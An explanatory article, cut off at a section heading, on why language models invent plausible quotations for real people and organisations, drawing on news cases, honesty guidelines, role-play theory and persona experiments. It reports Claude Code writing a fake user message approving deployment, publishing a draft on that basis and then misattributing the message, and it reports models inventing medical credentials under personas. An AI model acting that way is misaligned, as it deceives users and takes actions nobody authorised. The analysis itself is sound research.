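# Why language models invent in-character statements for people and organisations they know well

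## What it means for a model to invent an in-character statement

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes invent a sentence and present it as a real person's words. One such sentence appeared in *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book that Steven Rosenbaum, the director of a media nonprofit, published in May 2026. In a chapter on AI lies, Rosenbaum quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher as writing that "the most sophisticated AI language model is like a mirror". According to the rest of the passage, the mirror shows people their own morality, "polished and articulate, but ultimately empty behind the surface", and follows no ethical framework, only its training data and its creators' objectives. In the New York Times article *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI* (2026), Swisher said she "never said that" and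 thought the AI had made it up, not Rosenbaum. Rosenbaum said he had used ChatGPT and Claude in his research, writing and editing, and acknowledged "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes", of which the newspaper had found more than half a dozen.

The passage is reasonable as a remark about AI. Many critics compare language models to mirrors, and training data and developers' objectives do shape what a model writes. Only the attribution to Swisher is false. It looked right because she is a prominent technology journalist, and readers would expect a crisp warning about AI from her in such a chapter. Because the page made sense, an editor would have noticed the error only by looking for the passage in Swisher's own work.

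An *in-character fabrication* is a statement that a model falsely attributes to a real speaker but that fits what is known about that speaker. The speaker can be a person, a company, a court or a campaign group.

### How a language model comes to write a quotation

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most tokens are short words or parts of words. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a token given all the tokens before it is p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), and the probability of a whole sentence is the product of these probabilities for each of its tokens.

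The model acquires its probabilities in *pretraining*, where it learns to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles, computer code and web forum conversations. Doing this well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Barack Obama. But models "do not store text like a database", as Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its *Notice On Model Training* (2024). A model can reproduce some passages word for word (this is called recall), usually ones that many documents repeat. For most of what a person has said, the model retains something closer to a general impression of how they talk and what they think.

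A pretrained model only continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers *fine-tune* it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, making the replies they like more likely and the rest less likely. According to Marks and colleagues, the fine-tuned model is still a predictor, and it predicts how a helpful assistant would reply. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Several of the errors below come from assistants that cited a source for the words they got wrong.

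*Hallucination* is the general name for a model's false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Nothing about a person makes one birthday more likely than another, so a model that doesn't know the date can only guess among 365. By contrast, Swisher's published work gives strong hints about what she would say about AI, so a model that lacks any particular sentence of hers can still compose one close to her views.

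Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, offer a more exact definition that helps with quotations. An evaluator first specifies a reference world, which is whatever determines the truth for the task, such as a source document, a database or the known facts. The evaluator then splits the model's output into single claims and marks each one true, false or unknown against that world. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their constructed examples, a chief executive in a news article blames supply problems for a revenue shortfall, but in a model's summary of the article she praises the company's strong performance. The summary contains a hallucination because the article is the reference world and she doesn't say this in it.

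On this account, the mirror passage makes two claims, one about AI and one about Swisher. The reference world for the claim about Swisher is the record of what she actually said, in texts, recordings and messages. The claim is false when checked against that record, even if the remark about AI is sensible.

### The three conditions

A model produces an in-character fabrication when it attributes a statement to a real speaker who did not say it, and the statement fits the speaker.

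Quotation marks are the clearest way to present words as something a person said. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a libel case about disputed quotations, they generally "indicate a verbatim reproduction" and lend authority to the statement and credibility to the writer. But a statement can also be presented as real in indirect speech. Asked about Hungary's prime minister Viktor Orbán, ChatGPT answered that the Finnish reporter Janne Toivonen "writes that" Orbán had concentrated power by restricting media freedom and weakening the independence of the judiciary. Toivonen's broadcaster checked the article ChatGPT cited and found nothing in it about weakening the judiciary. ChatGPT added that claim without quotation marks, and it is the sort of thing an article about Orbán would contain. Role-play is different, because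 a user who asks for an imaginary speech does not take it for a record of what someone said.

It is hard to prove that someone did not say something. Living speakers can answer for themselves, as Swisher did by text message, but they may not remember everything they have said. Another person in Rosenbaum's book, the philosopher Lee McIntyre, would say only that he had never used a certain phrase "to my knowledge". A checker can search the source if the model names one, but otherwise has to search everywhere and may still miss an unrecorded talk. Liu and colleagues' third value, unknown, is useful here. A quotation that nobody can find is highly suspect, but a careful checker will call it unverified before calling it invented.

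Whether a statement *fits* is a matter of degree and depends on who judges. Swisher complained about the tone of the mirror passage ("I also sound like I have a stick up my butt"), so it suited her in topic but not in voice. Rosenbaum quoted the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made* as stating that emotions are "how we construct truth". That sounds like Barrett to someone who knows little more than the book's title, but she told The New York Times that the quotations were not in the book and were also wrong, and that "truth" is a concept she tends to avoid in science. The best judge for the definition is probably a reader who knows the speaker's public work moderately well, rather than the speaker or a stranger, because that reader might have doubted a statement that did not fit.

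Models sometimes invent statements that don't fit the person they are attributed to. Mark Sableman, an American media lawyer, found an article on a clickbait site that quoted him misstating a basic point of libel law. The article's theme was that publishers must verify every assertion, which is wrong for public figures under American law. *AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You* (2026) suggests that the program made up the quotation to suit this theme. If that is right, the surrounding text influenced the quotation more than anything the model had learned about Sableman. The same site later published a second invented quotation, which he describes as "closer to my actual writings". Only this second quotation is a plausible in-character fabrication. Fit matters because a libel lawyer would have been puzzled by the first quotation but would have no such reason to question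 one that fitted well.

The definition depends on the difference between two questions. A good answer to "What would Swisher say about AI?" is a *simulation* that resembles her, while a good answer to "What did Swisher say about AI?" is a *report* of something she said. The mirror passage is a decent, if a bit stiff, answer to the first question. As an answer to the second it is false, and it would still be false if the model had caught her voice perfectly.

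### Neighbouring errors

There are several other ways to get a quotation wrong, and they are easy to mix up with this one because the printed result looks much the same. A useful list comes from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, drew up after journalists at 22 broadcasters had evaluated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. It contains four types of error with direct quotes:

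- fabricated quotes, which are "completely invented rather than incorrectly rendered";
- altered quotes, where somebody did say something, but in other words;
- quotes with the wrong speaker, or with a misleading description of the speaker;
- quotes without a proper signal that they are quotes, for example with the quotation marks missing.

In-character fabrication overlaps with the EBU and BBC's "fabricated" type, which does not depend on whether an invented quote suits anyone. For instance, Google's Gemini wrote that Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, and put the epithet in quotation marks. The German broadcaster ZDF could not find the epithet in the source that Gemini gave. It appears to be a fabricated quote, but it has no named speaker to be in character for. Conversely, the sentence about Toivonen and the judiciary falls outside the toolkit's section on direct quotes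 because it has no quotation marks, and wording such as "X writes that" would not bring it within that section.

**Altered quotations.** The EBU and BBC report that accompanies the toolkit prints an altered quotation beside the original. Sharon Graham, who leads the British trade union Unite, had said that her members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". The assistant Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". It kept the sum and roughly the same complaint but replaced nearly every other word with a near-synonym. Unlike the mirror passage, this quotation is based on a real statement, which a reader who follows the citation will find.

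ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". His economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said it, and the source ChatGPT cited correctly named her. Strictly, the case could meet all three conditions: ChatGPT presented the words as Zelensky's, on this evidence he did not say them, and they are what one would expect from him. It is still better to distinguish misattribution from fabrication, because "fabrication" implies that the model composed the words. Here it copied them and got only the name wrong, so a search for the phrase will lead to the real speaker.

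Language models in general have difficulty identifying who wrote a quotation. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of genuine quotations and asked who wrote each one. On a set of nearly 8,000, strong models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, named the right author only about a quarter of the time. The models had no documents to consult, and many of the authors in the set were not very famous.

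**Loose paraphrase.** Rosenbaum quoted McIntyre on the use of falsehood "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value". McIntyre had not said this verbatim, but he found the ideas "concordant with my work" and added, "One might say that about my work, without the quotation marks". As a summary of McIntyre's views, the sentence would only need to represent them faithfully, but quotation marks make it a claim about his words. Assistants also make the opposite mistake of leaving the marks off real quotes. The American broadcaster NPR complained that Perplexity had run direct quotes and paraphrases together with no marks to tell them apart.

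In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, listed five people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted as EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. None of them is on EFF's staff. EFF tried to contact the site, which then published a story quoting an EFF executive director who does not exist either. EFF left open whether software or a person had made these people up.

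An invented statement can be in character for an organisation even if the expert quoted does not exist. In a September 2025 post, EFF described an *Arabian Post* article that quoted a non-existent EFF expert, "Linh Nguyen", as saying that crowdsourced neighbourhood policing is useful for transparency but open to misidentification and fear-mongering. The quote sounds much like a digital-rights group, so if we treat EFF as the speaker, it is a reasonable candidate for an in-character fabrication. The invented person makes it easier to catch, because checking a staff list is enough to expose it.

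EFF also found invented quotations from its real staff, which have no such weak point. Markus Kasanmascheff, who edits a technology site that had published some of them, blamed AI tools and told EFF that its name in particular seemed to attract "non-existing quotes", though he could not explain why. This is weak evidence, because it is one editor's impression and he was excusing himself. But it is consistent with models inventing most readily for a *predictable actor*, meaning a person, institution or role whose statements on a subject can be guessed well from past ones. Even so, EFF described a quotation that another site attributed to EFF's Corynne McSherry as "not at all in line with EFF's stance".

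In-character fabrication differs from a deliberate lie, although a writer who knowingly makes up a quotation can produce the same words. Jeffrey Masson, the plaintiff in the Supreme Court case, accused the journalist Janet Malcolm of doing this knowingly. Indiana University's *Supreme Court decides on the rules of the quotation game* reprints the Court's summary of his claim, which was that she had used quotation marks "with full knowledge of the inaccuracy". The accusation did not hold up at trial. According to *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, a jury found some of the statements false but not written with the recklessness that libel requires. Whether a quotation is a lie depends on what the writer knew, but we can identify in-character fabrication from the words, the record and the fit alone, without deciding whether a language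 model knows or intends anything. An honest person can also pass on a fabricated quotation, so Rosenbaum's statement that he had "no intention of fabricating any viewpoints" can be true.

### A guess that turns out right

Suppose a user asks for a politician's comment on a new law. The model has no record of one, so it composes a likely sentence, and the politician happens to have said exactly those words. Is this an in-character fabrication?

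A lucky guess is not an invented statement under the definition, because the speaker did say it. Nor is it a hallucination under definitions based only on truth, such as Liu and colleagues' account, because no claim in the output is false. They also describe an older usage, from research on automatic summaries, in which any passage that the source document does not support is a hallucination even if it is correct, so the lucky guess would be an error.

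The older usage has a point. When a model guesses a quotation correctly, a reader who wants only that quotation loses nothing, but one who is deciding whether to trust the model's next quotation is misled, because the model produced the true sentence the same way it would produce a false one. It still seems best to call the lucky guess a true report made without grounds and to leave it out of the count of fabrications, though the count will then understate how often a model is guessing.

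The size of the gap depends on the statement's length and predictability. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly producing each next word of what somebody really said. Its chance of matching a whole five-word line is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For the mirror passage, which is 53 words long, the chance is 0.9⁵³, or about 0.4%. A model could often match short, formulaic quotations by luck, but it will practically never match long, distinctive ones that way.

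Repeating the question may not expose a formulaic guess. DeepSeek-V3 answered with a different birthday every time, which showed that it was guessing. But a model guessing at a formulaic statement could easily produce the same one on every attempt and appear to remember it.

### A stock line from an organisation that said nothing

A company has an accident and issues no statement, but a model generates a quote from its spokesperson: "we take this matter seriously". One might argue that little has gone wrong, because the line is nearly empty, almost any company would say it, and this company would hardly mind being quoted as saying it.

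Something close to this happened when the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted a city council spokesperson as saying "We have taken measures to support Birmingham City Council employees", along with a phrase about changes to their work arrangements. The EBU and BBC report that the quotation is not in the cited source and "cannot be found elsewhere", and they conclude that it appears to be made up. The wording is slightly off, since a council spokesperson would more naturally say "our staff". But the content would suit any employer in a pay dispute, which makes the quotation hard to doubt. It is also hard to disprove, because a press officer may once have emailed something similar to a local reporter.

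If the council said no such thing, this is an in-character fabrication, even though the line has almost no content. It is in character in a weaker sense than the mirror passage, because it suits a role that thousands of organisations share and owes almost nothing to Birmingham in particular. It is false because it implies that the council responded, and readers often want to know whether an organisation responded. When The New York Times asked about Rosenbaum's book, the book's publisher, BenBella Books, did not reply, and the distributor, Simon and Schuster, declined to comment. The newspaper printed both facts. A model that filled the gap with "we take this matter seriously" would have led readers to believe, wrongly, that the publisher had responded about the book.

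## The difference between simulating a speaker and reporting one

A user who types "Kara Swisher on AI, two sentences" might want a passage that sounds like her or one that she wrote. A speaker s in a situation c, such as an interview about AI, would say x with probability p(x | s, c). The set R(s) contains everything s has in fact said. A simulation succeeds if x looks like a draw from p(x | s, c), but a report succeeds only if x is in R(s).

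A simulation of a speaker can be better or worse, and many different sentences would be acceptable. Someone who has read Swisher for years can judge a simulated quote at a glance, but still has to check a reported quote against the article or the recording.

A true report can also be a bad simulation. If a senator who has voted against every tax rise for twenty years announces support for a bill that raises taxes, the announcement is out of character, but it is what a reader who asks about the senator's position on the bill needs to know. A model that answered from p(x | s, c) would instead say that the senator opposed the bill.

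### Sincere and performative assertion

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. An assertion is performative if both sides know that it does not directly express the speaker's own views. Claude can therefore brainstorm counterarguments, write a persuasive essay or play a part without breaking the rules, even if much of what it writes is false.

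Someone who writes "Swisher wrote that AI is like a mirror" is sincerely asserting that Swisher wrote this, not that AI is like a mirror. An imaginary Swisher monologue written at a user's request is performative, so it is not a sincere claim that Swisher said those words or that they are true.

An assertion is performative only if both speakers know it doesn't directly express the speaker's own views. Suppose the user with the two-sentence request pastes the result into a book as a real quotation. The model may have produced an imitation, but the user took it for Swisher's words, so the assertion wasn't performative. It is harder to say that the model lied, because the constitution's rule against deception forbids *trying* to create a false impression, and a model can create one without doing anything that counts as trying.

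OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The company announced a new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version rests on five values, including honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

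The older version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that by default the assistant must not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", but it may write untrue things where a reasonable user would not expect the truth, as in creative writing or role-play. In one worked example, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up official statistics. The approved reply cites the Ministry of Finance for an unemployment rate of 2.3%, and a note explains that this isn't lying because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

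The approved reply is an invented statement from an institution, and the same sentence would be a fabrication in a news summary. Only the user's request marks it as satire, and that context is lost when somebody copies the sentence into another document. The constitution's honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions, so whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else falls under its rules on avoiding harm.

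The two tests could give different results, since Anthropic's depends on what both sides know and OpenAI's depends on what a reasonable user would expect. They agree on the two-sentence request, because a reasonable user could well expect the actual words. The 2025 Spec also ranks the answers open to an unsure model, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An invented sentence in quotation marks is a confident wrong answer, so it ranks last, well below an admission that the model can't find the words.

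### Role-players and simulators

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a language model is playing a character when it appears to assert something. A hidden preamble before the conversation describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the model continues the script as that assistant would. In their view, there is no true voice underneath the character, and a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". If a user asks for the capital of France, the best way to stay in character is to answer "Paris".

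They also consider a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. If it names France, the 2018 winners, as the reigning champions, they would describe it as playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. A question about what somebody said involves two layers of performance, because the model plays an assistant and the assistant quotes Swisher. Whether the assistant gives a real line, makes one up or admits that it has none depends on the kind of assistant the model is playing. For example, an assistant played as a careful archivist would admit that it has none, but one played as a glib party guest might not.

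A company that offers the public an assistant for factual questions is offering reports, however the underlying model is best described, so a made-up quotation can be a failed report. This answers the most serious objection to the role-play view as an account of factual answers, which is that if everything a chatbot writes is a performance, none of it seems to be a sincere assertion. A man who plays a doctor in a clinic is held to the standards of medicine, unlike an actor who plays one on stage, because patients act on what he tells them. Shanahan and colleagues accept something similar when they write that a user who had sent real money to a real bank account would find little consolation in learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

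They also suggest regenerating an answer several times to tell whether the model invented it or learned wrong information. Invented answers will vary widely in meaning, while learned errors will stay much the same. The test misses formulaic guesses, because they hardly vary either.

The 2022 essay "Simulators", which a writer called janus posted on the forum LessWrong, draws a related distinction between a base model, which has had pretraining but no fine-tuning, and the characters in the text it generates. It calls the model the simulator and the characters simulacra. A simulacrum can be honest, mistaken or deceitful, but these terms don't apply to the simulator, in roughly the way that a speaker's honesty is not a property of the laws of physics.

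Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" picks nothing and only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

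On the simulator view, a question about what Swisher said can work the same way. Unless the model has memorised a real passage, no particular quotation exists before the model writes one. It samples one from the range of lines she might have written. A base model continuing a magazine profile will put a quotation where the profile needs one, and it favours real quotations only to the extent that training made them more probable.

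This account is harder to apply to ChatGPT or Claude because both have been heavily fine-tuned. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the effect of fine-tuning on their metaphors is unclear, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down. Marks, Lindsey and Olah keep much of the account in their persona selection model, but they argue that fine-tuning has made one character, the assistant, dominant. If they are right, developers can reduce invented quotations by changing the assistant into a character that checks the record or admits to having none.

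### Thucydides, Janet Malcolm and the gaps in archives

Writers mixed simulation with report long before language models existed. The Athenian historian Thucydides included many long speeches in his history of the Peloponnesian War and explained near the beginning how he had written them. He had heard some himself and learned of others from informants, and it was hard to remember any of them word for word. So he made his speakers say "what was in my opinion demanded of them by the various occasions", while "adhering as closely as possible to the general sense of what they really said" (Richard Crawley's translation). The first quotation describes simulation and the second describes reporting, and classicists have long argued about how the two fit together.

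The most natural reading is that Thucydides reports the gist of each speech and simulates the wording. He could do that only where he knew the gist. He may well have heard Pericles' funeral oration in Athens. But he was in exile in 416 BC, when Athenian envoys negotiated in private with the leaders of the island of Melos, and he still gives their conversation line by line. His statement of method covers both passages, so a reader can't tell from it how much evidence he had for each.

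Readers of a modern magazine expect quotation marks to enclose a speaker's actual words, though American libel law allows some changes. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the Supreme Court held that a deliberately altered quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if the alteration materially changes the meaning. The Court refused to treat every change beyond corrections of grammar as a falsehood, partly because journalists often have to reconstruct interviews from notes. It also rejected a lower court's more forgiving rule, which protected an altered quotation if it was a rational interpretation of an ambiguous remark.

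Janet Malcolm quoted Jeffrey Masson as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo", but on tape he had said that he was much too junior for important analysts to be caught dead with him. The Court thought a jury could find a material difference between the two statements. It saw no material difference between his taped remark that he "just liked" a new name and the printed version, "it sounded better".

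This test compares the printed words with an original, but a wholly invented quotation has no original whose meaning it could preserve. It is also a test for libel, so an inaccurate quotation can pass it. The Court noted separately that some works, such as docudramas, historical fiction and conversations that an author recreates from memory, signal that their quotations are not literal. Malcolm's article gave readers no such signal. The Court's observation applies directly to language models, and it is close to Anthropic's distinction between sincere and performative assertion, except that the reader takes the place of the second speaker.

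In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) propose using invention openly. They build on "critical fabulation", the scholar Saidiya Hartman's method for writing about people whom the archives of slavery left out. A writer using it describes what might have happened, stays within surviving evidence and keeps speculation separate from fact. To test whether language models could help, Sui and colleagues made timelines for 156 little-known people from an archive of Black writing. They removed one event at a time and asked models to supply it. A guess counted as correct if it scored high enough on a measure of similarity to the real event.

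The best model, GPT-5-chat, peaked at 59.7%, and most models stayed below 50%. On average the models recovered 44.8% of events about a person's role or position, but only 24.9% of "cognitive" events, which cover opinions, inner states and changes of stance. Sui and colleagues suggest that opinions are harder to recover because the surrounding events contain fewer clues to them.

None of this is false reporting as long as the reconstructions stay labelled, because the method produces several possibilities without presenting any of them as fact. But its score for opinions is low. By that measure, a historian who dropped the label and printed one guess as a person's actual view would be wrong about three times in four. Sui and colleagues list provenance tracking, a record of where each reconstruction came from, as future work.

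### If the speaker would have agreed

Steven Rosenbaum's book credited Lee McIntyre with an invented sentence, which McIntyre found broadly in line with his own work. If he had liked it enough to sign it gladly, one might argue that the invention was harmless because it gave readers a true picture of what he thinks.

People can adopt words that somebody else wrote. Press officers often draft quotations for chief executives, and it is fair to report one as the executive's statement once the executive has actually approved it. A model's prediction that the speaker would approve is only another guess from p(x | s, c), so it can't turn a simulation into a report. Nor is it an independent check, because if the model represents the speaker wrongly, the same error will affect both the quotation and the guess about approval.

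Readers also lose something when the guess is right, because they treat a quotation as evidence. Let V be the claim that Swisher holds a certain view, and let Q be the appearance of a quotation in which she expresses it. By Bayes' rule,

P(V | Q) / P(not V | Q) = [P(Q | V) / P(Q | not V)] × [P(V) / P(not V)].

If the quotation comes from the record, the first ratio on the right is large, because people more often express views they hold than views they don't. If a model composed the quotation from her reputation, it would have written the same sentence whether or not she still holds the view, so the ratio is 1 and the reader should learn nothing. But a reader who was 80% sure of her view, and who mistakes the quotation for a real one and gives it a ratio of 20, will end up about 99% sure. The extra confidence has no basis, even if she does hold the view.

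Saying something is also an act, and people keep many of their opinions to themselves. If a central banker privately expects a recession, an invented quotation to that effect could move markets even though it matches the banker's opinion. The Court in *Masson* noted that a false attribution can injure someone's reputation whether or not its content is true, because the manner of expression, or the mere fact of having said it, can suggest a trait or an attitude that the person doesn't have.

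The objection is right that such a quotation harms the speaker less than an embarrassing one would. Most of the remaining harm is to readers.

### Darwin and the aether

A model could keep simulation and report separate only if something inside it differed between the two. The philosopher David Chalmers has distinguished a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to measure a difference of this kind. They had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin and checked whether the models' internal representation of truth changed along with their words.

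The experiment compares two kinds of claim that are false by today's knowledge. *Era-believed* claims are ones the character being played would have accepted, as Darwin would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. *Era-false* claims are ones the character would have rejected, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin changes only what a model writes, the model should still represent both kinds as false internally. If the role also changes those internal representations, the model should begin to represent the era-believed claims as true. The team used 120 claims of each kind for each of 15 personas, ten of them named people and five generic types from various periods.

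The researchers used truth probes to read the models' internal state. These are simple classifiers that take the numbers inside a model as it processes a statement and estimate whether the statement is true. They trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Most of the work used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

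With only a prompt describing the character, the model answered every question about its identity in character. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona, it did so 98.4% of the time. Yet this fine-tuning raised the probe's scores for falsehoods believed in the persona's era by only 0.05.

In a second test, the team presented a claim as if the model had just made it, then wrote, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned model defended era-believed claims 14.2% of the time, era-false claims 0.5% of the time, and true claims that the character would have accepted 64.9% of the time. It often backed down while staying in character. Playing Darwin, for example, it answered, "I confess I am no physicist", and withdrew the claim about the aether.

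Heavier training had larger effects. In Open Character Training, developers write a short constitution for a character, train the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, and then train it on the character's reflections about itself. The team also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, leads it to endorse harmful claims on many other subjects.

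| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Rise in probe score | Claims defended under challenge | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it concerns harmful falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, rather than falsehoods that people of a particular era believed.

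Light role-play mostly left the model's representation of facts unchanged. In a shorter account of the work, Sturgeon and colleagues guess that models are "very good at pretending to be wrong". But every method of inducing a persona made the probe somewhat favour era-believed claims over era-false ones. The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants models to simulate people without distorting their representation of facts.

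The experiment is much weaker evidence about quotations. The probes tested claims about the world, and "the aether carries light" is false whoever says it. An invented quotation depends on a different claim, "Darwin wrote that the aether carries light", and the experiment didn't test whether models have an internal signal for claims like that. A model could clearly represent that there is no aether and still have no signal for whether a sentence about it came from Darwin's letters or was made up by the model. The experiment also relied on facts that the model had learned well. In-character fabrication happens when the record is missing, so there is no stored fact that could stay unchanged while the model plays the role.

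Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may respond to coherence or likelihood instead of truth, and their figures give some reason to take this seriously. Falsehoods that people of the era believed scored 0.43 after fine-tuning. Only 0.05 of that came from the fine-tuning, so they must have scored nearly 0.4 before the model played anyone. The probe seems to have scored plausible falsehoods as partly true from the start. An invented quotation that suits its speaker is also a plausible falsehood, so a probe of this kind might have trouble identifying it as false. In the challenge test, the model abandoned about a third of the true claims when pressed, so abandoning a claim is only weak evidence that the model had represented it as false.

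A model playing a role can also answer a sincere question in character. Diep (2025), in *When Models Fabricate Credentials*, gave 16 open-weight models professional personas and asked them how they had acquired their expertise. Without a professional persona, the models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of their replies. With a neurosurgeon persona, they disclosed it in only 3.6% of replies to the first question, and models described medical school and surgical residencies that never happened. With a financial adviser persona, the figure was 35.2%, which suggests that how often models stay in character depends a good deal on the role.

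Diep then varied the neurosurgeon's instructions. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 23.7% to 65.8% across all questions. A general instruction to prioritise honesty added less than five percentage points. The developer who writes such a persona knows that it is a performance, but the user who asks about medical training may not, so the exchange doesn't meet Anthropic's condition that both speakers know. Diep measured what models write about themselves, and the results may not carry over to statements about other people. They do suggest that an instruction has to specify where a performance stops, rather than ask for honesty in general.

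### When the invented speaker is the user

A chatbot can also invent its user's words. The programmer Gareth Dwyer reported two cases in January 2026, in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands and change files on a computer. In one case, Dwyer asked it to run a local preview of a draft article and list the five worst typos. It listed them, then produced the message "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer questioned this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

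In the other case, Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered its own question with a rather good simulation of a busy, polite user. In the reply, which began "That's enough, thanks!", the simulated user singled out a price of $875 for flights between Amsterdam and Johannesburg and promised to check the Paris route manually.

In the typo case, the model first simulated the user by writing the message about deploying, then falsely reported that the user had written it ("that was your message"). The model had the conversation in its input, whereas it presumably lacked a record for the Swisher passage. Because the invented message was an instruction, the agent acted on it.

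In April 2026, Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* blamed the harness, the software that passes messages between the user, the model and its tools. OpenAI's message format, which the 2025 Model Spec describes, illustrates the explanation. Each message has a role label, such as "user" or "assistant", which the application sets, and content, which the model generates when it is the assistant's turn. The label also determines a message's authority, and the assistant's own earlier messages have none, unlike the user's instructions. If Claude Code works in a similar way, and its software filed one of the model's messages under "user", the model would later see that message labelled as the user's. If it then said "That was your message", it would be reading the record correctly, but the record would be wrong.

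The error could also come from the model. A model that can continue a dialogue can write either side of it, and in OpenAI's format the model generates the signal that ends its turn. If it doesn't stop there, the most likely continuation is often what the user would say next. The model may then mistake this invented message for one the user wrote. This could happen even if all the labels were correct.

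An update to Dwyer's April article, which reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News, casts doubt on his first explanation. One reader supplied a transcript in which Claude asked itself "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated the question as the user's approval. Others reported similar mix-ups with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. Dwyer noticed that the problem seems to appear when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once.

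A bug in Claude Code would not explain mix-ups on ChatGPT's website, so these reports make a fault in the models more likely. But they are anecdotes, and long conversations could also cause software errors, because the software may have to cut or rearrange the history to make it fit. Screenshots can't settle the matter because they show what the interface displayed, not the labels the model received. A log of those labels could settle individual cases. The software was at fault if an invented instruction reached the model under the user's label and the model had not written that label itself. If the instruction arrived under the assistant's label, the model misread a correct record.

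## Why missing words are replaced by typical ones

Suppose a user asks what a senator said about a new tax bill. She has opposed tax rises for twenty years, but the model has stored nothing she said about this bill. Her name, the subject and the genre still narrow down what the model is likely to write. Her name makes her party's vocabulary and her favourite phrases more likely. The subject rules out her remarks on farming and foreign policy. A news quotation usually takes a position in a sentence or two, so the model is unlikely to write a joke or a page of qualifications.

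Each token the model writes further narrows the range of likely continuations. After "This bill would", verbs such as "punish" and "hurt" are far more probable than "help", because they followed similar words in similar speeches. The model produces a statement typical of this senator on taxes without checking it against a recording. It could instead write that it can't find a statement, but often it doesn't, partly because a familiar name can have the same effect on the model as a known fact.

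### Recall and composition

A simple mixture describes this. Let r be the probability that the model reproduces the recorded words, x*. Otherwise it simulates the speaker by drawing from p(x | s, c). If we leave aside the answers in which it abstains, the probability that it writes x is

q(x) = r · 1[x = x*] + (1 − r) · p(x | s, c),

where 1[x = x*] equals 1 if x is the recorded statement and 0 otherwise. A model can fail to produce words that it has stored in some form, so r measures successful recall and not storage. And p has to be the model's own estimate, which may differ from how the speaker really talks.

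As an illustration, suppose the model recalls the senator's statement with probability r = 0.2, whatever she said, and otherwise guesses from her past, which gives her usual line on taxes a probability of 0.6. If she used that line again, the model gets her statement right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. If she instead backed the bill, in words that her past made only 1% likely, the model gets her statement right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.21, and gives her usual line 48% of the time.

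### Predictability as entropy

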